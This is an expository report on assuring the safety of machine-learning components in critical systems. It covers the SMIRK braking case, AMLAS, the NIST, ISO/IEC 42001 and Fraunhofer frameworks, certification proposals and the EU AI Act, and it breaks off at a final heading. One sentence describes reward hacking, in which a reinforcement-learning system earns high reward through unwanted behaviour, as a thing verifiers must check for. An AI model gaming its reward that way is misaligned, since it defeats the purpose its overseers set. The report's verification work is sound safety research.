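The team also tested the complete system in the simulator. Testing every combination of pedestrian, position, speed and angle would have taken 2,430 scenarios, so the team chose 25 that together cover every pair of values at least once. It added 13 scenarios with plain shapes, then repeated the set with small random changes. SMIRK braked for the pedestrian at the first opportunity in all 25, including four with the road worker, and never braked for a shape.

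In two of the 25 scenarios, the car still hit the pedestrian. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 58 km/h, and braking barely reduced its speed. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before the collision. Both count as passes because the requirement is only to start braking.

### From errors per image to ghost braking per hour

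An assessor would want to know how often the car brakes unnecessarily, which a rate per image doesn't measure directly. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that engineers generally cannot measure risk in a model, so they have to translate safety into quantities such as false positives. Si, Krini and colleagues object that the usual quality criteria in computer vision do not account for safety, and they construct reliability functions for pedestrian detection instead.

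SMIRK processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. If every image counts and the errors are independent, the permitted rate of 0.1% gives 36 false detections an hour, which is more than drivers would accept.

But the radar's four-second trigger prevents most images from counting. Suppose, purely for illustration, that something other than a pedestrian sets off the trigger once every ten hours, and that each encounter lasts the full four seconds, or 40 images. One false detection is enough to trigger the brakes. The chance of at least one in 40 independent images is

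1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 3.9%.

At one encounter every ten hours, this comes to one ghost braking about every 255 hours, or slightly more than one a year for someone who drives 300 hours a year (another assumed figure).

Errors in consecutive images are unlikely to be independent, because the images are nearly identical. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the detector would misread an object in all 40 images or in none. The chance of a misreading per encounter would then be 0.1%, and ghost braking would occur once in 10,000 hours. The same error rate per image is therefore compatible with hazard rates that differ by a factor of nearly 40.

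The choice of images also affects the error rate. Ghost braking can occur only when no pedestrian is present, but more than 96% of the verification images within 80 metres contain one. By the team's count, about half of the detector's 330 false positives were pyramids. Dividing the number of pyramids by the roughly 5,900 images without a pedestrian gives an error rate of nearly 3%, about 28 times the permitted rate per image.

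The safety cage caught all of these errors. However, the verification data includes only 40 scenarios with shapes, and images from the same scenario are too similar to count as separate trials. If a system makes no errors in 40 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 7% (at the 95% confidence level). With one encounter every ten hours, the system could brake falsely as often as once every 140 hours. To support a claim of one false braking per 10,000 hours, the team would need about 3,000 varied encounters without a false braking.

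A camera normally gets many chances to correct the error of missing a pedestrian, but SMIRK loses much of this advantage. Once the safety cage has rejected an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, whatever later images show. If the cage rejects a road worker when SMIRK first detects them, SMIRK will not brake for them at all.

Engineers can also do the calculation in the opposite direction, which is better practice. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of AMLAS, does this for a car that must recognise stop signs. It starts with the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful and competent driver. It then takes account of how many signs the car will pass, how many images it will get of each, how many detections it needs before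 it reacts, and how far away it must start braking. The result is a requirement to detect the sign in 95% of images within 80 metres. The paper names all these factors but gives no values for them, so a reader cannot check the 95%.

### What the safety case leaves open

Borg and colleagues argue that they have shown how to provide sufficient evidence that the learned component is safe within its operational design domain. That domain is a single-lane country road in clear daylight with the sun overhead, a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Excluding other traffic is a big concession, because the obvious danger of ghost braking is that another car hits the braking car from behind.

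The evidence also comes entirely from a simulator. Every simulated pedestrian has the same radar signature and every plain shape has a simplistic spherical one, so more realistic signatures might have changed the system test results. SMIRK's online repository, which RISE Research Institutes of Sweden maintains, includes the warning "Under no circumstances shall SMIRK be used in real vehicles". The safety case also does not cover deliberate attacks, because ISO 21448 excludes them.

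The safety case received a respectable amount of independent checking for a research project. The Infotiv engineers who led the verification had no part in developing the model, and reviewers from all the partner organisations inspected the requirements and the data specification line by line. But Infotiv belonged to the project, and the first three authors decided among themselves that SMIRK had passed the tests for its two main requirements. The only outside check that Borg and colleagues mention on the finished case was a journal's peer review, and no certification body assessed it.

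The industrial partners were highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, even though the system exists only in a simulator. Borg and colleagues warn that legal discussions like these can stall a project completely. The project team responded by removing most of the record of which partner had contributed what and adding disclaimers.

### Lessons the authors drew

More encouragingly, Borg and colleagues found that AMLAS and ISO 21448 worked well together in practice, since ISO 21448 covers the whole system while AMLAS specifies the evidence for the learned part. They could also apply both after building an early prototype, which is useful for companies because they rarely start from scratch.

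Synthetic data caused more trouble. The background in real footage contains a wide variety of things that are not pedestrians, while a simulated scene contains only what somebody puts there. At first, the detector could not tell simulated pedestrians from plain shapes, and adding images of cylinders to the training data proved essential. How to specify such negative examples for simulated data remains an open question.

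The team also spent a lot of time agreeing on what its measurements meant. An image counts as a false positive if the detector's box overlaps too little with the correct one, even if the box contains a pedestrian. Newcomers found it hard to see how a detected pedestrian could be a false positive. Borg and colleagues recommend internal training on this, and they reserve "ghost braking" for errors of the whole system.

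Some of the choices that affected safety looked like routine engineering. Developers who train several versions of a network need a formula to select the best, and that formula determines which errors matter most. Borg and colleagues considered including fairness in theirs but chose a simpler measure that an assessor could understand. They also had to decide which part of the image to send to the autoencoder. Given the whole image, it could detect nightfall or fog, but a cone on the road changed the image too little to be detected. Sending only the area around the detected object worked much better.

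### AMLAS since the SMIRK study

Developers have since used AMLAS beyond cars. Paterson and colleagues describe its use for a wildfire alert system and for a tool that recommends drug and fluid doses for patients with sepsis. In the sepsis project, the first two stages were the hardest because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what an unsafe treatment was. Paterson and colleagues welcome the SMIRK case as independent evidence of the method's benefits and limitations.

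Their 2025 version gives much more weight to the period after deployment. Developers must now record their assumptions about the hardware and expected inputs, check them against the real platform, and monitor the component in use. These steps matter because the original analysis can miss hazards. For example, after a prostate cancer tool entered clinical use, staff found that it could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the diseased tissue.

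AMLAS was designed mainly for networks trained on labelled examples before deployment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. Such a system generates its own data as it acts, so the adapted version, AMLAS-RL, replaces the three datasets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. The verifiers must also look for *reward hacking*, where the system earns a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted.

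Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. It had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. In 500 random trials, it reached the goal 60.8% of the time and spent an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. The verification team then ran 250 trials that began close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle failed two of its three requirements. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage. Even the random trials don't show that the vehicle stayed within the 20-step limit on every mission, because 15.5 is only an average.

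A 2024 safety case for a small physical vehicle, the Quanser QCar, builds on both AMLAS and the SMIRK case. It applied only three of AMLAS's six stages, and only after the learned component was finished. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists AMLAS and its reinforcement learning version among the current methods for assuring systems with learned components. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) has mapped both AMLAS and ALTAI onto its own objectives for autonomous systems, so a team that has used one can see where the other fits.

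*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) objects that AMLAS deals mainly with development and does not fully address systems that continue to learn or adapt in use. This would affect the last planned version of SMIRK, which retrains its network inside the car. The paper also points to a shortage of software for managing the evidence. That work could grow quickly, given that one pedestrian on an empty road already involves 34 items. Paterson and colleagues themselves list open questions, including how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds.

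## NIST, ISO and Fraunhofer frameworks applied to critical systems

The SMIRK team could draw on car-industry standards and a method written for learned components. Many organisations start instead from general frameworks designed to suit any organisation and nearly any AI system. Three widely used ones are the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and Fraunhofer's AI Assessment Catalog.

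Electricity companies are a good test of these frameworks. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. It describes this as a repeat of the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on a cybersecurity problem they still have. A faulty control system at a utility can cut off people's electricity or water, which is more serious than the needless fraud alert a faulty model might produce at a bank.

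### A switching adviser for a power grid

Suppose the company that runs a transmission grid buys a neural network that recommends switching actions. Control-room staff can reroute power by opening and closing switches in substations, usually to relieve an overloaded line. The model, trained on recorded and simulated states of the grid, takes in the latest measurements and proposes an action, which a staff member accepts or rejects.

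This adviser poses several hazards. It could recommend opening a line whose load then overloads the neighbouring lines, which disconnect in turn until a whole region loses power. It could recommend energising a line that a repair crew is working on, or recommend nothing while an overload builds up. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI depends on infrastructure that itself increasingly depends on AI, so a blackout might disable the data centre where the adviser runs, just when staff need it most.

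The person who approves each action is a safeguard only if they really check it. After a thousand good recommendations, they may accept the next one out of habit. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace staff gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in.

### What each framework would produce

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023, is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. To govern the adviser, the company would decide who is responsible for it and write policies for its use. Mapping means describing where the adviser will work, who relies on it and what could go wrong. A diligent team would probably find most of the hazards above at this point. The company would then test the adviser to measure its performance, and manage the risks by ranking them and deciding what to do about each. Under the framework, the company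 decides how much risk to tolerate and needs no outside approval.

ISO/IEC 42001 adds independent certification. It sets requirements for an organisation's *AI management system*, the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which the organisation runs its AI work. An independent certification body audits the organisation and can refuse or withdraw the certificate. The certificate covers the management system, not the adviser. An auditor may pick the adviser's file as a sample and check that the company assessed its risks as its own procedures require, but does not decide whether the adviser is safe enough for a control room. EASA certifies the aircraft as well as approving the organisation that designs it, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent certificate for the product.

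The Fraunhofer catalogue, published in English as *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, comes closest to an assessment of the adviser itself. Fraunhofer wrote it for both developers and assessors. The assessor starts by profiling the application's function, structure and intended setting, then considers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each dimension, the assessor first determines how much protection the application needs. Reliability would probably matter much more than data protection for the adviser.

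The catalogue divides each dimension into risk areas. For each area, the assessor analyses the risks, sets objectives and criteria, and examines the measures taken in the data, the AI component, the surrounding system and daily operation. The risk areas under reliability include performance in ordinary cases, robustness, error detection and uncertainty estimation. Functional safety is a separate risk area. An assessor could therefore ask how the adviser performs when several lines are out for maintenance, whether it detects when the grid is in a state it was never trained on, and whether conventional software blocks any action that would overload a line.

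This would be the most useful file of the three for a safety engineer. But Fraunhofer holds that quality criteria depend heavily on the application's context, so the assessor still has to get the limits elsewhere. Because the catalogue only supplements existing schemes, the company would also need another procedure for the switchgear and the ordinary software around the model.

| | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | Fraunhofer catalogue |
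|---|---|---|---|
| Object | An organisation's handling of AI risks | An organisation's AI management system | One AI application |
| Criterion | Good practice under four functions, with a risk tolerance the organisation chooses | The requirements of the standard | Objectives and criteria for each risk area |
| Judge | The organisation itself | An outside certification body | The developer or an assessor |
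| Result of failure | None under the framework | No certificate | A poor assessment, with no legal force of its own |

Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten governance instruments, including the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. They rated the AI RMF strong on measurement and only partial on assurance, and ISO/IEC 42001 the other way round. Using both would not combine these strengths, because the outside auditor would still judge the management system, while the company itself would measure the adviser.

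### What the company would still lack

The company would probably produce a list of risks, but not necessarily of hazards. A risk register can list "poor data quality" next to "crew electrocuted" without connecting them. In a hazard analysis, the team would trace how an outdated maintenance record could lead the adviser to energise the wrong line, and what would prevent it.

The lack of a tolerable failure rate is more serious. Suppose the adviser makes 20 recommendations a day, or 7,300 a year, and staff catch 90% of the dangerous ones. Suppose also that the company will accept one dangerous action actually carried out per 100 years. (All these figures are invented.) If *p* is the chance that a recommendation is dangerous, then

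7,300 × *p* × 0.1 = 0.01, so *p* ≈ 0.0000137,

or one dangerous recommendation in 73,000. To support this at the 95% confidence level, the company would need about 219,000 independent test cases without a single dangerous recommendation. At 20 a day, that would take 30 years. The company would therefore have to do most of its testing in simulation and show that the simulator was realistic enough.

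If 99.9% of recommendations were safe, about seven a year would be dangerous, and staff would carry out one of those roughly every 16 months. A report of that 99.9% figure would still look excellent in any of the three assessments. If staff became complacent and caught only half of the dangerous recommendations, the company could allow no more than one dangerous recommendation in 365,000 to meet its original target.

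The company has no limit on failures and no grading of the hazards, so it cannot assign an integrity level. Nobody independent has approved the adviser either. An outside assessor could use the Fraunhofer catalogue, but the company does not have to hire one or follow their advice.

Finally, the frameworks lack rules for re-approval. Suppose the supplier retrains the adviser on data from last winter. Certification bodies normally revisit an ISO/IEC 42001 holder every year and renew the certificate after three, however many models the company has retrained. The AI RMF encourages continuous testing, and the Fraunhofer catalogue has risk areas for changes during operation. Both help a company notice that the adviser has changed, but neither requires the company to stop using the new version until an independent party approves it.

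### NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure

NIST adapts its framework to particular technologies and sectors through *profiles*. It published one for generative AI in July 2024 and announced another for critical infrastructure on 7 April 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the new profile will cover sectors including energy, water and transport.

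So far, the profile is only a plan. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) sets out its aims in two pages and invites interested people to join a working community. NIST does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026. Its programme page, *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program*, was last updated on 30 September and mentions no finished profile. NIST is also revising the AI RMF, so the profile may be based on a text that is about to change. The name may change too, because an executive order of 29 September directed NIST to use the term "super intelligence" in its communications.

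The plan is still much closer to a grid company's needs than the general framework. Sheh and Stanley intend to cover predictable behaviour, safe failure and *graceful degradation*, in which a system in trouble loses some functions but keeps the essential ones. Several of their examples resemble the switching adviser. One is AI for maintaining system stability with "verifiable performance guarantees". Another is a plant-monitoring system whose operators watch for conditions outside the range in which engineers have verified it, a range similar to an operational design domain.

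The profile should also help companies communicate their requirements to suppliers, which is useful because a developer of neural networks may know little about grids. The company could, for example, require in its contract that the adviser recognise unfamiliar grid states, stop making recommendations and alert the staff.

Sheh and Stanley describe practices for operators "to consider". They promise measurable steps, which might eventually include limits on failure rates, but they mention no integrity levels, no approving body and no rules for approving a retrained model. A profile of a voluntary framework cannot make approval compulsory, so a regulator or a large buyer would have to do that.

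### The Swiss scheme and its 95 methods

Forster, Schilling and colleagues tried to supply the technical detail that general frameworks leave out. In a Swiss project with CertX, a company that certifies functional safety and cybersecurity, they developed a certification scheme for AI systems, which they describe in *AI Assessment in Practice*. They analysed 38 standards, laws and guidance documents and turned them into objectives, each with one or more *means of compliance*, which may be a process, a document or a technical test.

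| Part of the scheme | Objectives | Means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |

Only two of the 139 objectives fall under safety, but this somewhat understates the scheme's value for safety, because many of the reliability objectives also bear on it. Assessors examine a model's performance on ordinary inputs, heavily disturbed inputs and inputs from outside its operational design domain. For the switching adviser, these might be a normal weekday, a storm with faulty sensors, and a grid layout that did not exist when the developers trained it. The scheme did not yet cover fairness or privacy.

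The team also catalogued 95 technical methods for testing a model and more than 55 metrics. They chose 50 methods and 35 metrics for trials, based on relevance, running time, and the computing power and information each one needs. The catalogue is useful because standards rarely specify which test to use. But one of the sample objectives, which requires the applicant to choose and justify performance metrics and state the expected performance, leaves the target to the applicant. A grid company could therefore meet the objective with a target that allows seven dangerous recommendations a year.

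The applicant also classifies the system's risk as minimal, limited or high, and the certifier then checks the classification. These legal categories come from the EU AI Act and are much coarser than integrity levels.

The scheme handles changes to a model better. The team built software that automatically retrains and retests a model whenever its code or data changes, and stores the results with the version that produced them. If the adviser's supplier used such software, every retrained version would come with new test results. Someone would still have to decide whether those results were good enough to put the new version into service.

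Forster and colleagues tried their methods on two image-recognition systems, one that classifies skin lesions and another that detects vehicles on construction sites. They conclude that the trials show the scheme is effective in varied settings, but they report no figures from them. They do not say how many objectives either system met, whether either would have earned a certificate, or whether the tests found a dangerous fault that the developers had missed. The trials show that the tools can run on two kinds of real data, but not that a certified system is safer than an uncertified one.

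### Safety terms without the safety method

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security company Trail of Bits, argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) that AI researchers have borrowed terms and techniques from safety engineering and cybersecurity without the methods that make them work. This can create a false sense of safety, because a company that uses the right terms appears to have done the work they describe.

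Khlaaf's first example is the word "safety". Many AI researchers use it to mean *alignment*, or getting a system to pursue the goals people want. She classifies alignment as an ordinary system requirement. In safety engineering, a system can do what its owner wants and still be dangerous. The switching adviser might relieve overloads quickly and cheaply, as the company intended, by energising a line that a crew is working on.

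She also objects to the use of *failure modes and effects analysis*, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and what would follow. This method suits hardware, whose parts wear out at random, at rates engineers can measure. Software failures are systematic, meaning the same fault produces the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. If the adviser has learned to misjudge a rare grid state, its failure rate depends on how often that state occurs, and a test on a year of mild weather could miss the problem.

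*Red teaming* has changed meaning in a similar way. In cybersecurity, it is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect an intruder and respond. In AI, it usually means trying to get harmful outputs from a model. Khlaaf thinks "stress testing" would be a better name, and she traces the mistake to a general confusion between security, which protects a system from its surroundings, and safety, which protects the surroundings from the system.

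The criticism only partly applies to the three general frameworks. Khlaaf distinguishes *risk management*, an organisation's continuous process for handling all its risks, from *risk assessment*, a systematic method for finding and evaluating the risks of a particular system. She classes the draft of ISO/IEC 42001 as risk management and leaves it outside the scope of her paper. On her account, a company is not wrong to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, but it would be wrong to present the certificate as an assessment of the adviser.

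Her remedy is to define an operational design domain for every AI system and look for hazards inside it. She describes the domain in five categories: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the organisation's assets. The category for people covers the roles a human overseer may have. One of these is the "warm body", who is present but contributes little. A control-room employee who approves everything could easily become one. For each hazard, the assessor multiplies its probability by its severity.

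Defenders of general frameworks can reply that these have to serve many uses, and that a failure limit set for a grid would not suit a tool that sorts job applications. NIST argues similarly in its draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) that AI has so many uses that organisations need an approach they can adapt. The draft sets out a four-stage method by which an organisation designs its own tests.

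Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, show how hard it is to set general limits. They evaluate systems on eight dimensions and add a few vetoes so that a good average cannot hide a critical failure. An AI agent automatically gets the lowest safety score if at least 20% of its actions are unsafe. For the switching adviser, that threshold would be four unsafe recommendations a day. Raza and colleagues sensibly leave real-time control outside their framework because they consider the available tests for it too immature.

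Khlaaf had already answered much of this reply. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. She sees no reason for assessors of a general-purpose model to cover every conceivable task first when they could assess each intended use separately. Because uses vary, a general framework has good reason to contain no failure limit, but it could still require every user with a safety-critical system to set a limit, justify it and have somebody independent check the result.

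The weak point of Khlaaf's own proposal is that it depends on estimating the probability of failure. She acknowledges that nobody can quantify the failures of learned models as engineers do for control equipment, and she shares Terrier's doubts about testing and proof. A network's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. An operational design domain narrows the question considerably, but the company still needs a way to estimate how often its adviser fails within that domain.

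More than two years later, a British review reached a similar conclusion about the available software and guidance. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written with the European Trustworthy AI Association, draws on large research programmes and an international workshop in April 2025. It found wide agreement on principles and a growing number of toolkits for detecting bias, assessing fairness and explaining a model's decisions, but these toolkits often fail to meet the certification requirements of high-stakes sectors.

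The reviewers attribute part of the problem to missing specifications, without which testers cannot produce trustworthy results. They also found that audits are costly, that assessment still takes a lot of manual work, and that the field has no robust way of recording failures and learning from them. They do see significant progress in conventional machine learning with a defined operational design domain. This is encouraging for the switching adviser, since it has one narrow task. The review summarizes expert experience and does not test the toolkits against any particular safety standard, so it is better evidence of a common complaint than of how far each toolkit falls short.

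### Independent certification in tiers

In a July 2026 Digital Trust Council paper, Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue for their proposed certificate mainly on economic grounds. If buyers cannot tell a trustworthy AI system from an untrustworthy one with the same marketing, they discount everyone's claims, and a company that spends money on safety gets nothing for it. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

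Under the proposal, independent certifiers would examine the deployed system, including the people and procedures around it, and keep monitoring it in use. The lowest tier would rely on evidence that responsible developers already collect, such as test results and incident records. Each higher tier would require stronger evidence that the system does good. The thresholds would change as measurement improved.

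The paper takes this structure from other fields. Medicine ranks evidence from expert opinion up to randomised trials, and the LEED scheme for green buildings awards four levels of certification. The paper also cites SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how companies protect customer data, which became practically compulsory once large customers refused to buy without it. Grid companies could have the same influence over their suppliers. Connecticut has taken a step in this direction with a law signed in June 2026 that sets up a pilot programme for independent organisations to verify AI systems against the state's safety and governance objectives.

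The proposal would give the switching adviser an outside assessor of the deployed product and continued checks, neither of which the company gets from the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. The proposal is much weaker on rare failures. A LEED building can earn a certificate without a perfect score on any single criterion, but a safety-critical system should not be able to make up for a dangerous fault by doing well on other criteria. The proposal calls for a minimum standard for risk beneath the tiers but does not specify it.

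Evidence of benefit is also a poor substitute for evidence of safety. Suppose the adviser ran for five years, saved the company a lot of money and never made a dangerous recommendation. It would deserve a high tier, but its 36,500 recommendations would show only that dangerous ones are probably rarer than one in 12,000, which isn't enough to show that it meets the company's limit of one in 73,000.

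Certifiers may also come to serve the companies they are supposed to judge, a danger known as *capture*. Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge this and require certifiers to have no conflict of interest with the AI industry. They also call for governance in the public interest, openness about methods and conflicts, independent oversight, and regular reviews of whether different certifiers reach consistent results.

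These safeguards are reasonable, but the proposal leaves open who pays for certification. If developers choose and pay their certifiers, a strict certifier will lose business to a lenient one. Consistency reviews would expose a single lenient certifier, but not a decline in standards across the whole market. Independent expertise will also be hard to find, because few people understand both power grids and neural networks, and some of them will have worked for the suppliers.

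The best check on certifiers would be a public record of how often certified systems fail. Aviation requires incidents to be reported, but according to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, the United States has no standard, compulsory channel for reporting AI failures. Without one, a grid company would find it hard to tell whether the advisers in a higher tier cause fewer accidents.

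## The EU AI Act and critical systems

A grid company can choose whether to use the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or the Fraunhofer catalogue, but a company that sells a high-risk AI system in Europe must comply with the EU AI Act once it fully applies. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules aim to foster trustworthy AI in Europe, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. It bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and places few requirements on most AI systems. Its strictest requirements apply to *high-risk* systems, which include many that could injure people.

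### From principles to duties

The Act's duties turn most of the High-Level Expert Group's seven requirements into law. These duties apply mainly to the system's maker, which the Act calls the *provider*.

| Duty | What the maker must do | Nearest of the seven requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Find the hazards, reduce the risks and keep both under review | Technical robustness and safety |
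| Data (Article 10) | Train and test on relevant, representative data and look for biases | Fairness; data governance |
| Documentation (Article 11) | Write a file from which an authority can check compliance | Accountability |
| Logging (Article 12) | Make the system record events automatically | Transparency |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Enable people to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | Human agency and oversight |
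| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Reach an "appropriate" level of each and maintain it | Technical robustness and safety |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Follow written procedures for design, testing, data and monitoring after sale | Accountability |

Societal and environmental well-being has no direct counterpart here, and the Act leaves environmental matters largely to voluntary codes of conduct.

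Risk management is the duty closest to safety engineering. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the risk that remains from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". The supplier of the grid company's switching adviser would therefore have to treat the danger to a repair crew on the line as a separate hazard. Under the oversight duty, the supplier must also help control-room staff stay aware that they may come to rely on the adviser too much.

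### When the maker may assess itself

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The product rule applies if the system is a product, or a safety component of one, under an EU product law listed in Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The use rule is based on Annex III, which lists areas such as recruitment, policing and critical infrastructure.

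A *safety component* is a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure would endanger them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act to include this wording in July 2026. A part that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control does not count unless its failure would endanger someone. On a factory robot, a network that stops the arm when it detects a person is a safety component, but a camera that rejects scratched parts is not. A network that plans the arm's path to save time is a safety component only if a bad path could make the arm hit somebody.

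*Conformity assessment* is the procedure that shows, before a product is sold, that it meets the legal requirements. Depending on the system, the maker carries it out alone or uses a *notified body*, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) set out these options in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They work at Germany's national accreditation body, which vets such assessors, so they may be inclined to favour outside assessment.

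| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric uses in Annex III, such as remote face recognition | The maker or a notified body if the maker fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Other uses in Annex III, including safety components of an electricity supply | The maker |
| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices | Usually a notified body, under the procedure in the product's own law |
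| Products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft | Nobody under the Act; the sector's own law decides |

*Harmonised standards* are European technical standards that give manufacturers who follow them a legal presumption of compliance. Some laws in Section A let these manufacturers skip assessment by a notified body. If the product contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer may skip it only by also applying standards or official specifications that cover all the Act's technical requirements.

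Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* reproduces the steps of self-assessment. The maker verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and checks its own technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems. It then verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.

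The switching adviser would probably take this route, because its failure could electrocute somebody. A supplier whose mistake could black out a region checks its own work, although a supplier of face recognition may need an outside assessor. The adviser's supplier might even claim an exemption for systems that don't materially influence decisions, arguing that staff approve every action. That argument would be weak, because the product's whole purpose is to influence what staff do, and the supplier would have to document its reasoning for the authorities.

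Before the amendment was final, Jacobs and colleagues warned of gaps in both the original Act and the European Commission's proposed changes. The original text sometimes allowed an assessor to examine an AI system without examining the maker's quality management. They consider such an assessment inconclusive for a system that keeps learning or that nobody can fully predict. The proposal would have let some makers have only their quality management assessed. The European Parliament and Council closed both gaps in the final text, which requires an assessment of quality management, with continued surveillance, and keeps the provisions for examining and testing the system itself.

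They also criticize the Act for basing high-risk status on product laws that mostly predate it and don't account for the danger AI adds, and this criticism still applies. For example, most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment, even in the higher risk classes, so the high-risk duties don't apply to an AI safety component inside one.

### A robot arm and a car

Annex I divides products into two groups. The Act's duties apply directly to products in Section A, and the assessor checks compliance as part of the product's usual procedure. Section B covers aircraft, cars and trains, whose regulators had detailed approval systems long before the Act. The duties don't apply directly to these products, but the European Commission must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes new rules under each sector's own law.

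Until July 2026, the factory robot belonged to Section A, so its maker would have had to meet the Act's duties as well as the Machinery Regulation, the EU's law on machine safety. The amendment moved machinery to Section B because the two laws might overlap. The European Commission must now add requirements on high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

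The robot's maker must also determine whether its network counts as high-risk. Under the Machinery Regulation, an outside body must assess machine-learning safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A network that keeps learning in the factory clearly fits this description, but it is less certain whether one that the maker freezes before sale does. If it does not, and no other rule requires an outside assessor, the network would not count as high-risk, even though it would still control whether the arm stops before it hits someone.

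A car with a learned braking system has fallen under Section B from the start. A national authority must approve each type of car before sale, so the braking network probably counts as high-risk. This has little immediate effect, because the Act places no direct duties on the maker for data, logging or oversight. According to Jacobs and colleagues, no conformity assessment under the Act applies to vehicles, and the Act sets no timetable for adding its requirements to vehicle law.

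The robot is therefore better covered than the car, even though both are now in Section B. For machinery, the European Commission must ensure by a deadline that its rules reflect the Act's requirements. For cars, it has no deadline and must only take the requirements into account, so it can decide that existing vehicle rules are sufficient. That might be reasonable, since vehicle regulators know far more about braking than the drafters of a general AI law, but nobody can yet say which of the Act's requirements a braking network will have to meet.

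The amendment did add one option for cars. Member states may let makers test high-risk AI on public roads before approval, under a plan agreed with the authorities, to check whether it meets the Act's requirements.

### What applies in December 2026

The EU's member states gave the amendment their final approval on 29 June 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported, and it entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by a year for products. In December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the amendment, lists the dates, of which these matter most for critical systems:

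| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The European Commission must begin to take the high-risk requirements into account in new sector rules, including those for cars |
| 1 August 2027 | Guidance is due on combining the Act with product laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules are due that limit the Act's duties where a law in Section A protects people at least as well |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the uses in Annex III, such as the switching adviser |
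| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for products in Section A, and the AI requirements for machinery must apply |

The delay happened mainly because the harmonised standards were late. The European Parliament and Council acknowledge that late standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also told the European Commission to request further standards that would cover the Act and the product laws together. Until standards for the high-risk requirements are in place, a maker must work out for itself what "appropriate" robustness means. Without such standards, a maker of a Section A product would also be unable to use the route that avoids a notified body, unless the Commission issued its own specifications.

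If a maker has lawfully sold even one unit of a type before the duties begin, it may keep selling that type without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A supplier could put a switching adviser on the market in November 2027 and sell it for years. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The amendment doesn't say whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change, though this will matter a great deal.

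### "Appropriate" accuracy and no failure limit

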